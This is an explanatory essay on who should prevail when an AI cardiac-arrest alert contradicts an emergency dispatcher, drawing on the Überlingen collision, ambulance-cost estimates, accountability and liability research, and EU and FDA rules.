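The other case is the aircraft collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The device on each aircraft exchanges radio signals with those on aircraft nearby and calculates the time until they are closest. At cruising height, a warning ("traffic, traffic") sounds about 48 seconds before that point, and the pilots look out for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, the device issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb" or "descend". The two devices coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The designers assumed pilots would respond within five seconds without asking the air traffic controller.

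On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had shut down his visual collision warning and the main telephone line. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, describes the last minute as follows in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

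Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Its pilots were already pushing the nose down when, seven seconds later, TCAS called "climb, climb". In the Boeing it called "descend, descend", and the captain obeyed. On the Tupolev, the copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot flying briefly eased back on the controls. Then the controller, who did not know about either advisory, repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the nose down again. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was busy at his other screen. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

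The crew received the first instruction seven seconds before the second and had already begun to follow it. A dispatcher who has just started the fainting protocol when an alert appears is in much the same position.

Neither crew went against its training. The Tupolev's manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool and TCAS an additional one. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on American guidance that told pilots to follow TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, explains that the TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control in one place and told pilots to obey it over the controller in another.

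Judging by the recorded heights, the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had ignored its device and stayed at 36,000 feet. The FAA concludes that the planes would not have collided if both crews had followed their devices. Either precedence rule would probably have saved everybody if both crews had followed it.

Dispatch centres can make the same mistake. Suppose the call-taker treats an AI alert as raising the priority, but the radio dispatcher treats it as a comment and holds the ambulance for another call. Both follow a reasonable rule, but the patient gets no ambulance. Neighbouring centres that take each other's overflow calls have the same problem if an alert means "send now" in one and "consider" in the other.

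The aviation authorities had had some warning. In January 2001 a Japanese controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its pilots kept descending although TCAS instructed them to climb, while the other aircraft was descending in response to its own TCAS. A last-second dive avoided a collision but seriously injured nine people. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, pointed out in a letter of August 2002 that since 1997 its training objectives had required pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with the controller. Many pilots had evidently never learned this rule. ICAO's council adopted clearer rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November.

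The rule is now law in Britain, for example. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the flight path. The controller also stops being responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart until the pilot has returned to the controller's instructions. Responsibility therefore moves with authority, which doesn't automatically happen when a dispatcher follows an alert.

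The device's authority is also limited to the advisory. Pilots who have heard only "traffic, traffic" must still follow the controller's instructions. *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes pilots who ignored instructions because of a warning alone or something they had seen on the traffic display, and explains why this was wrong.

### Pilots still don't follow the device

Pilots still do not follow TCAS reliably, despite a clear rule, a legal duty and a famous disaster. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, examined 1,176 advisories from a year of radar data over the busiest part of Europe. Pilots flew "climb" and "descend" advisories correctly in no more than a third of cases under either of the two scoring methods used.

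The criteria were strict, requiring pilots to reach the required vertical speed within 8, 12 or 16 seconds. The more lenient method classed about 40 percent of responses as weak, which means many pilots did roughly the right thing, but too gently. About 5 percent, however, went the opposite way, as the Tupolev did.

Alert fatigue can't explain this. The data covered 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or one in about 7,200 hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years. Rarity may be part of the problem, because pilots can hardly get used to something that happens three or four times in a career. Airbus has responded with a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and to the guidance on the pilots' displays, which helps crews follow the advisory.

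This means that writing "the alert prevails" into a dispatch centre's rules would not determine what dispatchers do. An AED avoids this problem by not delivering a shock it hasn't advised. Software could similarly keep the extra question on the screen until the dispatcher enters an answer.

### Why these two cases are special

Both devices have one narrow job. An AED detects whether a shock could correct the heart's rhythm, and TCAS predicts whether two aircraft are about to collide. Each result leads to one clear action that takes seconds. Both devices are highly accurate, largely because an AED measures the heart's electrical activity and TCAS measures the other aircraft's distance and height, whereas a dispatch model has only a frightened caller's description of the emergency.

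BFU argued that the TCAS advisory should have the highest priority because it appears only when other safeguards, such as the controller, have failed or are wrong. By then, consulting the controller would use up the remaining time. TCAS also does not depend on the controller's radar, so it can be right when the controller is wrong. The Copenhagen model, by contrast, works from the same words as the dispatcher and misses many of the same patients.

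The Copenhagen alert meets the first two conditions fairly well. It detects one medical condition, and the response is to start compressions and send the full response team. But its accuracy falls far short, and no rule about who prevails can fix that. A more accurate model might deserve more authority. A model that could listen directly to the patient's breathing, with the phone held near the mouth, would be closer to an AED than one that reads a transcript.

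Taking the decision away from people also has a drawback. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people who only monitored an automated system noticed its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves. A dispatcher who only carried out the software's decisions would have trouble noticing that it had mistaken "scoring" for "snoring".

### What the raise-only rule would cost in ambulances

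Blomberg and colleagues estimate that following every alert in Copenhagen would have found 54 more cardiac arrests and required 1,519 more urgent ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest found. Over the trial's 16 months, that is roughly three more ambulances a day, in a service that already sent 116 a day with lights and sirens.

The true burden may be lower. The 1,519 calls are false alerts that got less than the full cardiac arrest response. Presumably some of those patients already had an urgent ambulance without the doctor's car, and others had a slower ambulance. So the rule would often have sped up an ambulance journey instead of adding one, and it would have increased demand most for the doctors' cars.

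If the rule saves one life for every 1,120 extra journeys, the rate worked out earlier for ignored alerts, it does more good than harm as long as each journey has less than a 1 in 1,120 chance of leading to someone else's death.

An extra journey can cause a death by making the nearest ambulance unavailable when somebody nearby needs it. Suppose the crew is gone for 45 minutes and the next one is eight minutes farther away. Under the King County formula, an eight-minute delay to the defibrillator and advanced care lowers survival by 26 percentage points for a patient with a shockable rhythm whose family is already giving compressions. Only about a fifth of arrest patients have such a rhythm, so the average loss across all arrest patients is around 5 points. The extra journey's expected harm then equals its expected benefit when the chance of another arrest in the same area during those 45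 minutes is about 1.8 percent.

The Copenhagen region has about three cardiac arrests a day, so the chance of one occurring somewhere in the region in any 45 minutes is nearly 10 percent. Sending an ambulance on a likely false alarm would do more harm than good only if that ambulance were the nearest cover for about a fifth of the region, so the rule is worth following until only about five ambulances are free.

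That figure is rough. Strokes, choking and serious injuries need the nearest ambulance too, so a cautious service might set the limit at ten or fifteen. A rural service could be at its limit all day if one ambulance covers a valley and the next is half an hour away. But the calculation shows that the right response to an equally accurate alert is different on a quiet morning than on New Year's Eve, when few ambulances are free. The service's medical director can set the limit in advance, and dispatch software can apply it automatically because it already tracks which crews are free.

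Sending more ambulances is probably the smaller part of the benefit. When an alert saves a patient whose arrest would have been missed, it is mostly because the caller started compressions earlier, which requires the dispatcher to recognise the arrest and give instructions. A rule that raised the code without changing the conversation would use just as many extra ambulances for a fraction of the benefit, so the dispatcher has to ask the question in every case.

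Suppose the fixed question does badly, revealing only half of the 54 arrests and leaving a quarter of the 1,519 false alerts still looking like arrests. The centre would then find 27 more arrests by sending about 380 more ambulances, or 14 per arrest, half as many as if it obeyed every alert. At ten seconds each, the questions would take about four and a half hours of dispatchers' time over the 16 months. The centre would still miss the other 27 arrests.

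The supply of ambulances should therefore decide whether the crew leaves before or after the answer. When plenty are free, the alert sends one immediately and the dispatcher asks the question while the crew drives. If the answer is reassuring, the crew turns back. On these assumptions, that would happen about 1,140 times in 16 months, usually within a minute or two of leaving. When few are free, the crew waits the ten seconds for the answer. In both cases, the dispatcher should have to ask the question, but should be able to raise the call's priority even if the answer is reassuring.

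Copenhagen's trial offered neither version. A dispatcher who thought the alert was probably wrong but worth ten seconds had no button for that.

### What ambulance staff want from it

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians from city, private and volunteer services about how they use technology now and where AI might help. The clinicians thought AI could make triage more accurate and improve coordination and training. They worried about legal and privacy problems, unreliable technology, software that misses the context, extra work, and losing their professional autonomy.

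The hopes are mostly for AI in a supporting role, and the worry about autonomy would be hard to reconcile with a rule that lets the device decide. Emergency crews rely on a shared understanding of what is going on, and Hou and colleagues worry more that AI could damage it, if some members of the team can't tell what the AI is doing or why, than about who has the last word. A crew that is sent to a "cardiac arrest" and finds a man sitting up in bed would want to know whether a dispatcher heard gasping or a model's score crossed a threshold. A line on the crew's screen could tell them, and would help them judge the next such call.

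Twenty-five interviews can't show how common any of these opinions is. The interviewees hadn't used the tool, and their views may change once they have. They also weren't dispatchers, who would have to deal with the extra question on every alert.

### Who decides in the systems now running

Centres have mostly avoided the problem by giving AI jobs in which it rarely contradicts anybody. These are some of the arrangements described so far, with one new one:

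| Place | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Screens repeat reports of a known crash when every call-taker is busy | The AI, for repeat reports; a person for everything else |
| Westcomm, Massachusetts | Takes non-emergency calls, in a phased rollout | Dispatchers keep the emergency calls |
| Hamilton County, Tennessee | Picks out keywords in live calls | A supervisor, who may listen in |
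| Uppsala and Västmanland (trial) | Marks the waiting patient with the highest risk | The ambulance dispatcher, after talking to the nurses |
| Copenhagen (trial) | Warns of a possible cardiac arrest | The call's dispatcher |

In New Orleans, AI decides whether to pass some 911 calls to a person. *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the software, made by Carbyne, can take a call only when all the human call-takers are busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported. It then establishes whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give an update, and if not, it passes the call to a person. The 911 centre has used the software for about two years, and objected when a July newspaper headline suggested that it would answer calls instead of people.

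"The device decides" is a sensible rule here. The task is narrow, and the AI can act only when the location and the state of the queue allow it, neither of which depends on the model's judgement. Without the AI, these callers would be left with a ringing phone, so it only has to do better than waiting.

The risk is that a repeat report of a crash can contain new information. The sixth person to call may be the first one standing next to the driver, and may be calling to say "he's stopped breathing." A rule that sorted calls only by incident would send that caller an update. A safer rule applies the raise-only principle on a small scale and puts any caller who mentions an injured person through to a human, however many people have already reported the crash.

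## Who answers for the decision

A precedence rule settles what the dispatcher should do during the call. If the patient dies anyway, the family will want to know who was responsible, and a newspaper or a court may ask too. A centre that has added AI to its protocol may struggle to tell them. The worry is an accountability gap, a harmful decision that no person or body can fairly answer for. The argument that AI advice creates such gaps in dispatch has four premises:

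1. When a dispatch decision harms somebody, some person or body should answer for it.
2. A dispatcher can fairly answer only for what she could have checked in the time she had.
3. The developer did not make the decision.
4. The people who approved the protocol did not approve the AI's part in it.

If all four hold, some harmful decisions will leave nobody who can fairly answer for them.

### Does the argument hold?

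Answering for a death can mean explaining it, compensating the family, fixing the cause or accepting punishment, and one person doesn't have to do all of these. Denmark, Norway and Sweden compensate many injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. Some deaths call for no punishment, because everybody at the centre acted reasonably on wrong information from the caller. But somebody still has to explain what happened and fix what can be fixed, and a dispatcher can't do that for a model she has no way to inspect.

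A dispatcher can only partly check an AI alert. She can't replay the call or look inside the model, so it would be unfair to blame her for not knowing whether the alert was true. But she can usually take ten seconds to ask the caller to say when the patient breathes, and it is fair to hold her responsible for skipping that question if the centre had told her to ask it.

The developer may have to answer for harm even though it did not make the decision, just as a company that sells faulty brakes answers for a crash even though the driver chose the speed. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries that a defect causes, even if they were not negligent.

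Deciding what counts as a defect is difficult. Copenhagen's model missed arrests in live use at almost the same rate its developers had measured on old recordings. A developer can fairly be blamed for hiding a weakness or shipping an update that makes the model worse, but it is much harder to blame one for misses at a rate the centre knew about when it installed the software.

The premise about the protocol's approvers describes how a centre might behave, and the centre can change that. A medical director can approve an alert just as he or she approves a script. This leads to the best reply to the whole argument, which is that the organisation running the centre can accept responsibility in advance. Before the software goes live, a named person would sign a document that covers:

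- how many arrests the software will probably miss (in Copenhagen, about 125 a year)
- what dispatchers must do when it contradicts the protocol
- how the centre will check whether it works worse for some groups of callers
- who can switch it off

After a death, the person responsible for how dispatchers use AI advice would have to defend that arrangement, and the dispatcher would have to explain only whether she had followed it. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, made a similar case in 2022, arguing that people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms and that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

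This reply depends on the organisation having real control over the model. A county centre with a handful of staff may be unable to test a vendor's model and may not hear about an update. If its director signs for the model anyway, the director is formally responsible for a death they could not have prevented. Accountability gaps are therefore avoidable, though small centres may well have them now.

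### The moral crumple zone

Even when nobody can fairly answer for a death, somebody may get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

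One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so operators used another indicator, which suggested there was plenty, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

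Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a startled pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model.

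Elish also explains why the blame could fall only on the pilot. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

She expected the same to happen after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

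Elish includes a contrasting case, in which people sued the manufacturer. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public.

The idea has limits. Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, mostly in America, not about what courts decide. She chose accidents that illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes, so operators who get too much blame can still deserve some of it.

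Emergency dispatch has most of the conditions she describes. Journalists can often get a recording of a 911 call within days. The system records the time of each alert alongside the dispatcher's actions. A model that misses 15 percent of cardiac arrests is working as designed, so the dispatcher will look like the only part of the system that failed.

### Maria and Tom

Maria and Tom are invented dispatchers. Maria takes a call about a man whose daughter says he has fainted. "Possible cardiac arrest" appears on her screen, but she is sure the daughter is right, so she closes the alert and gives advice on fainting. The man dies. Tom gets the same alert on a similar call and sends the nearest ambulance with lights and sirens. His patient has in fact fainted. Meanwhile, a woman two streets away has a cardiac arrest, the next ambulance is eight minutes farther away, and she dies.

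The log will record that the software was right and that Maria closed the alert. It won't record that, on Copenhagen's figures, about 27 in 28 of the alerts that dispatchers disagree with are false, or that her screen's only options were to send everything or ignore the alert. If her centre had a fixed question for these calls and she skipped it, she deserves a good share of the blame. If it had no such question, whoever designed her choices deserves more of the blame than she does.

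Nobody is likely to blame Tom, and nobody should, because he followed the alert as his centre wanted. But perhaps nobody will answer for the woman's death either. Her family knows the ambulance was slow but has never heard of the man who fainted, and Tom may never hear of her. This gap is more worrying than the one in the argument, because it exists even if everyone's duties are clear. Only the centre can see both calls, so it could count each month how many patients waited while the nearest crew was out on a false alert, and publish the number.

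If a centre punishes mistakes like Maria's but never looks for ones like Tom's, its dispatchers will learn that it is safer for them to obey every alert, whether or not an ambulance is free to send.

### How mock jurors judge people who disagree with AI

Several experiments have tested whether potential jurors would treat somebody like Maria more harshly because of the alert. They all concern doctors, and none involves a decision made in seconds.

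Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged invented lawsuits. In one lawsuit, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers kept the radiologist's mistake the same and varied what the AI had found and what participants knew about it.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
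|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A correct alert raised the share of people who blamed the radiologist by nearly 20 percentage points, although the radiologist had done nothing different. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and that telling them its error rates corrects this assumption.

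Maria's lawyer would want the jury to hear the figure of 27 in 28. A lawyer for a dispatcher who had trusted the absence of an alert would instead cite Copenhagen's live period, when only about one in 1,000 of the calls the model left unflagged was a cardiac arrest. That rate makes the dispatcher's trust look reasonable, at least on an ordinary call.

The same team then tested whether it matters when the radiologist looked at the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI. Among those told that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 percent sided with the patient. The share was 52.9 percent among those told that the radiologist had examined it both before and after seeing the result.

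That second figure is close to the 56 percent in the earlier experiment without any AI, so reading the scan first may cancel most of the penalty for disagreeing. But the radiologist who looked twice had also taken more care, and the experiment can't show whether the order or the extra care made the difference. If it was the order, a dispatcher would be better protected when the software records her answer about breathing before it shows the alert.

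Doctors may respond to the penalty by agreeing with the AI when they shouldn't. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients. In dispatch, some of the harm would fall on the next caller.

Another study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), varied whether the AI's advice matched normal practice. It asked a sample of American adults about a cancer patient harmed by a drug dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli,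 Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with new American participants, German adults and German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and don't use lay juries.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
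| Standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently by mistake.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. When the advice was unusual, ratings differed little whether or not the doctor followed it. Tacconelli and colleagues present their American result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7 in three years. People may be growing less impressed by AI, or the two studies may have reached different kinds of people, since they recruited through different companies.

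A dispatch protocol is a kind of standard care. If the script rates a call as minor and the alert rates it as critical, a dispatcher who follows the script resembles the doctor who rejected unusual advice, and these ratings suggest that jurors would be fairly lenient. The radiologist in the other experiments had no script to cite, which may be why so many people sided against them. The protocol might therefore protect Maria before a jury even if its rating was wrong.

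But applying this to dispatchers is a guess, because the study was about a different job. Tacconelli and colleagues list time pressure among the things that could change people's judgements. The participants also decided alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury.

### Disagreement that stays on file

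In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, some clinicians feared legal trouble, and participants also worried that overruling the AI would make their team distrust them. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid of going against it in a real emergency. Another thought that doctors would cope, because they already disagree with test results and use their own judgement.

Mastrianni and colleagues are concerned that if a hospital stores the AI's recommendations and a patient's lawyer can later obtain them, the doctor loses some authority to the AI but keeps all of the responsibility. They recommend written policies that define each team member's authority and legal protection, and training on those policies.

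*Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 professionals about managing patients with several long-term illnesses. Three worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI tool. Two thought the tool could help them by documenting the reasons for a decision. One family doctor would have felt comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for its mistakes.

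Dispatchers have worked with recorded calls for decades, and alerts add a record of what the software recommended at each moment. A centre could protect its staff by deleting those logs, but it would lose the best evidence on whether the alerts work. It would do better to keep them, along with a record of what the dispatcher had entered before each alert and how often such alerts are wrong.

### What the EU and the FDA require

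The EU AI Act of 2024 will soon make automatic logging compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priority, or triage emergency patients. Developers must build in the logging and a way for people to oversee the system. The centre that uses it must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

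The Act's article on human oversight requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. Awareness seems a weak defence, since the doctors trained in AI still did worse when given flawed advice. A centre could comply on paper by naming the dispatcher as the overseer, which would leave her to take the blame for failures she had little control over. The Act also requires that overseers have real authority and the training to use it, which should make such an arrangement harder to defend.

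None of these duties binds a dispatch centre yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but for this group of systems they now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament (2026) approved the delay in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to allow time for standards and support measures. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The 2024 text exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. A supplier might argue that the exemption covers transcription, although a transcription error can do as much harm as a bad alert.

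In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software and leaves the dispatcher's duties to others. Software that supports medical decisions counts as a medical device unless it meets four conditions in federal law. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the advice and so doesn't rely mainly on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (guidance, January 2026) says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this condition because the user is unlikely to have time for a review. It also says that automation bias increases when action is urgent. Its examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis.

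None of the FDA's examples comes from a dispatch centre, but "possible cardiac arrest" closely resembles the stroke and sepsis alarms. The exemption from regulation covers only software that advises health professionals, whom the FDA defines as people licensed, registered or certified by a state or similar body to provide health care. Many dispatchers don't meet that definition, so software that advises them wouldn't be exempt. Software that analysed the sound of the patient's breathing over the phone would probably fail another condition of the exemption too, since the FDA treats a program that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device.

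The FDA has not defined "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. A dispatcher's decision during a cardiac arrest call surely qualifies. It is less clear whether a ranking of patients who have already waited half an hour, like the one in the Swedish trial, does.

In the guidance, the regulator assumes that doctors and nurses can't check urgent advice, which supports the premise that a dispatcher can't either. A lawyer defending Maria could quote the guidance, but it isn't binding and doesn't settle who answers for a death.

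### How following a protocol protects dispatchers

Most American states protect dispatchers from lawsuits over ordinary negligence but not over gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. In Missouri, a father sued a 911 dispatcher after a car ran over and killed his son. The state's supreme court held in *State ex rel. Golden v. Crawford* that emergency-system employees are liable only for gross negligence.

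Some states tie the protection to the protocol:

- McKnight (1999), in *911 Dispatcher Limited Liability*, summarises a Minnesota law that exempted local governments from claims over instructions given by a certified dispatcher. The dispatcher had to act in good faith and base the instructions on protocols that the agency had adopted.
- The Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 41.507* (2019) gave immunity to volunteer dispatchers in counties with fewer than 100,000 people if they followed a priority dispatch system in good faith. The local medical director had to have approved its protocols.
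- Florida's *Emergency Medical Dispatch Act* (2025) goes as far as defining emergency medical dispatch as "the function of utilizing emergency medical dispatch protocols".

Under laws like these, a dispatcher who follows the script is in a strong legal position. Her position is much less clear if she departs from it because of an alert. The law may not protect her even if her action was right for the patient, but it may protect her if she follows the script and ignores a correct alert.

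An alert could also weaken the general protection against negligence claims. Illinois law allows suits against public bodies for "willful and wanton" conduct, which includes conscious disregard for others' safety. AELE, which publishes legal case summaries for law enforcement, describes a 2016 ruling that let such a claim over a 911 call go forward. A dispatcher who fails to recognise an arrest has made an ordinary mistake. If the log shows that she closed a box reading "possible cardiac arrest", the family's lawyer can argue that she knew of the danger and disregarded it. Her answer would again be that nearly all such alerts are false, so the centre needs to have measured the rate.

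An organisation's legal immunity may not cover all of its work. The Durango Herald reported on a New Mexico family who blamed a dispatcher's missteps for delaying help to a child who died. A state law protects local governments that run 911 systems, but the state's supreme court ruled unanimously that the law did not affect immunity for how that call was handled. Using AI advice involves both activities, because choosing the software is part of running the system and acting on its alert is part of handling a call.

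Suppliers may have protection too. North Carolina's *GS 143B-1413* limits liability for developing and operating the 911 system and protects some vendors, but it waives the limit to the extent that insurance covers the claim. If an AI supplier counted as one of those vendors, the law could shield both the dispatcher and the company from a family's claim. Given the insurance exception, one possible remedy is for a centre to require its AI supplier to carry insurance for such claims.

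A centre can also make the alert part of the protocol by having its medical director adopt the fixed question about breathing. A dispatcher who skipped the question would then be departing from the protocol. Maria would have a clear duty to ask it, and the medical director would be the person who approved the AI's part in the decision.
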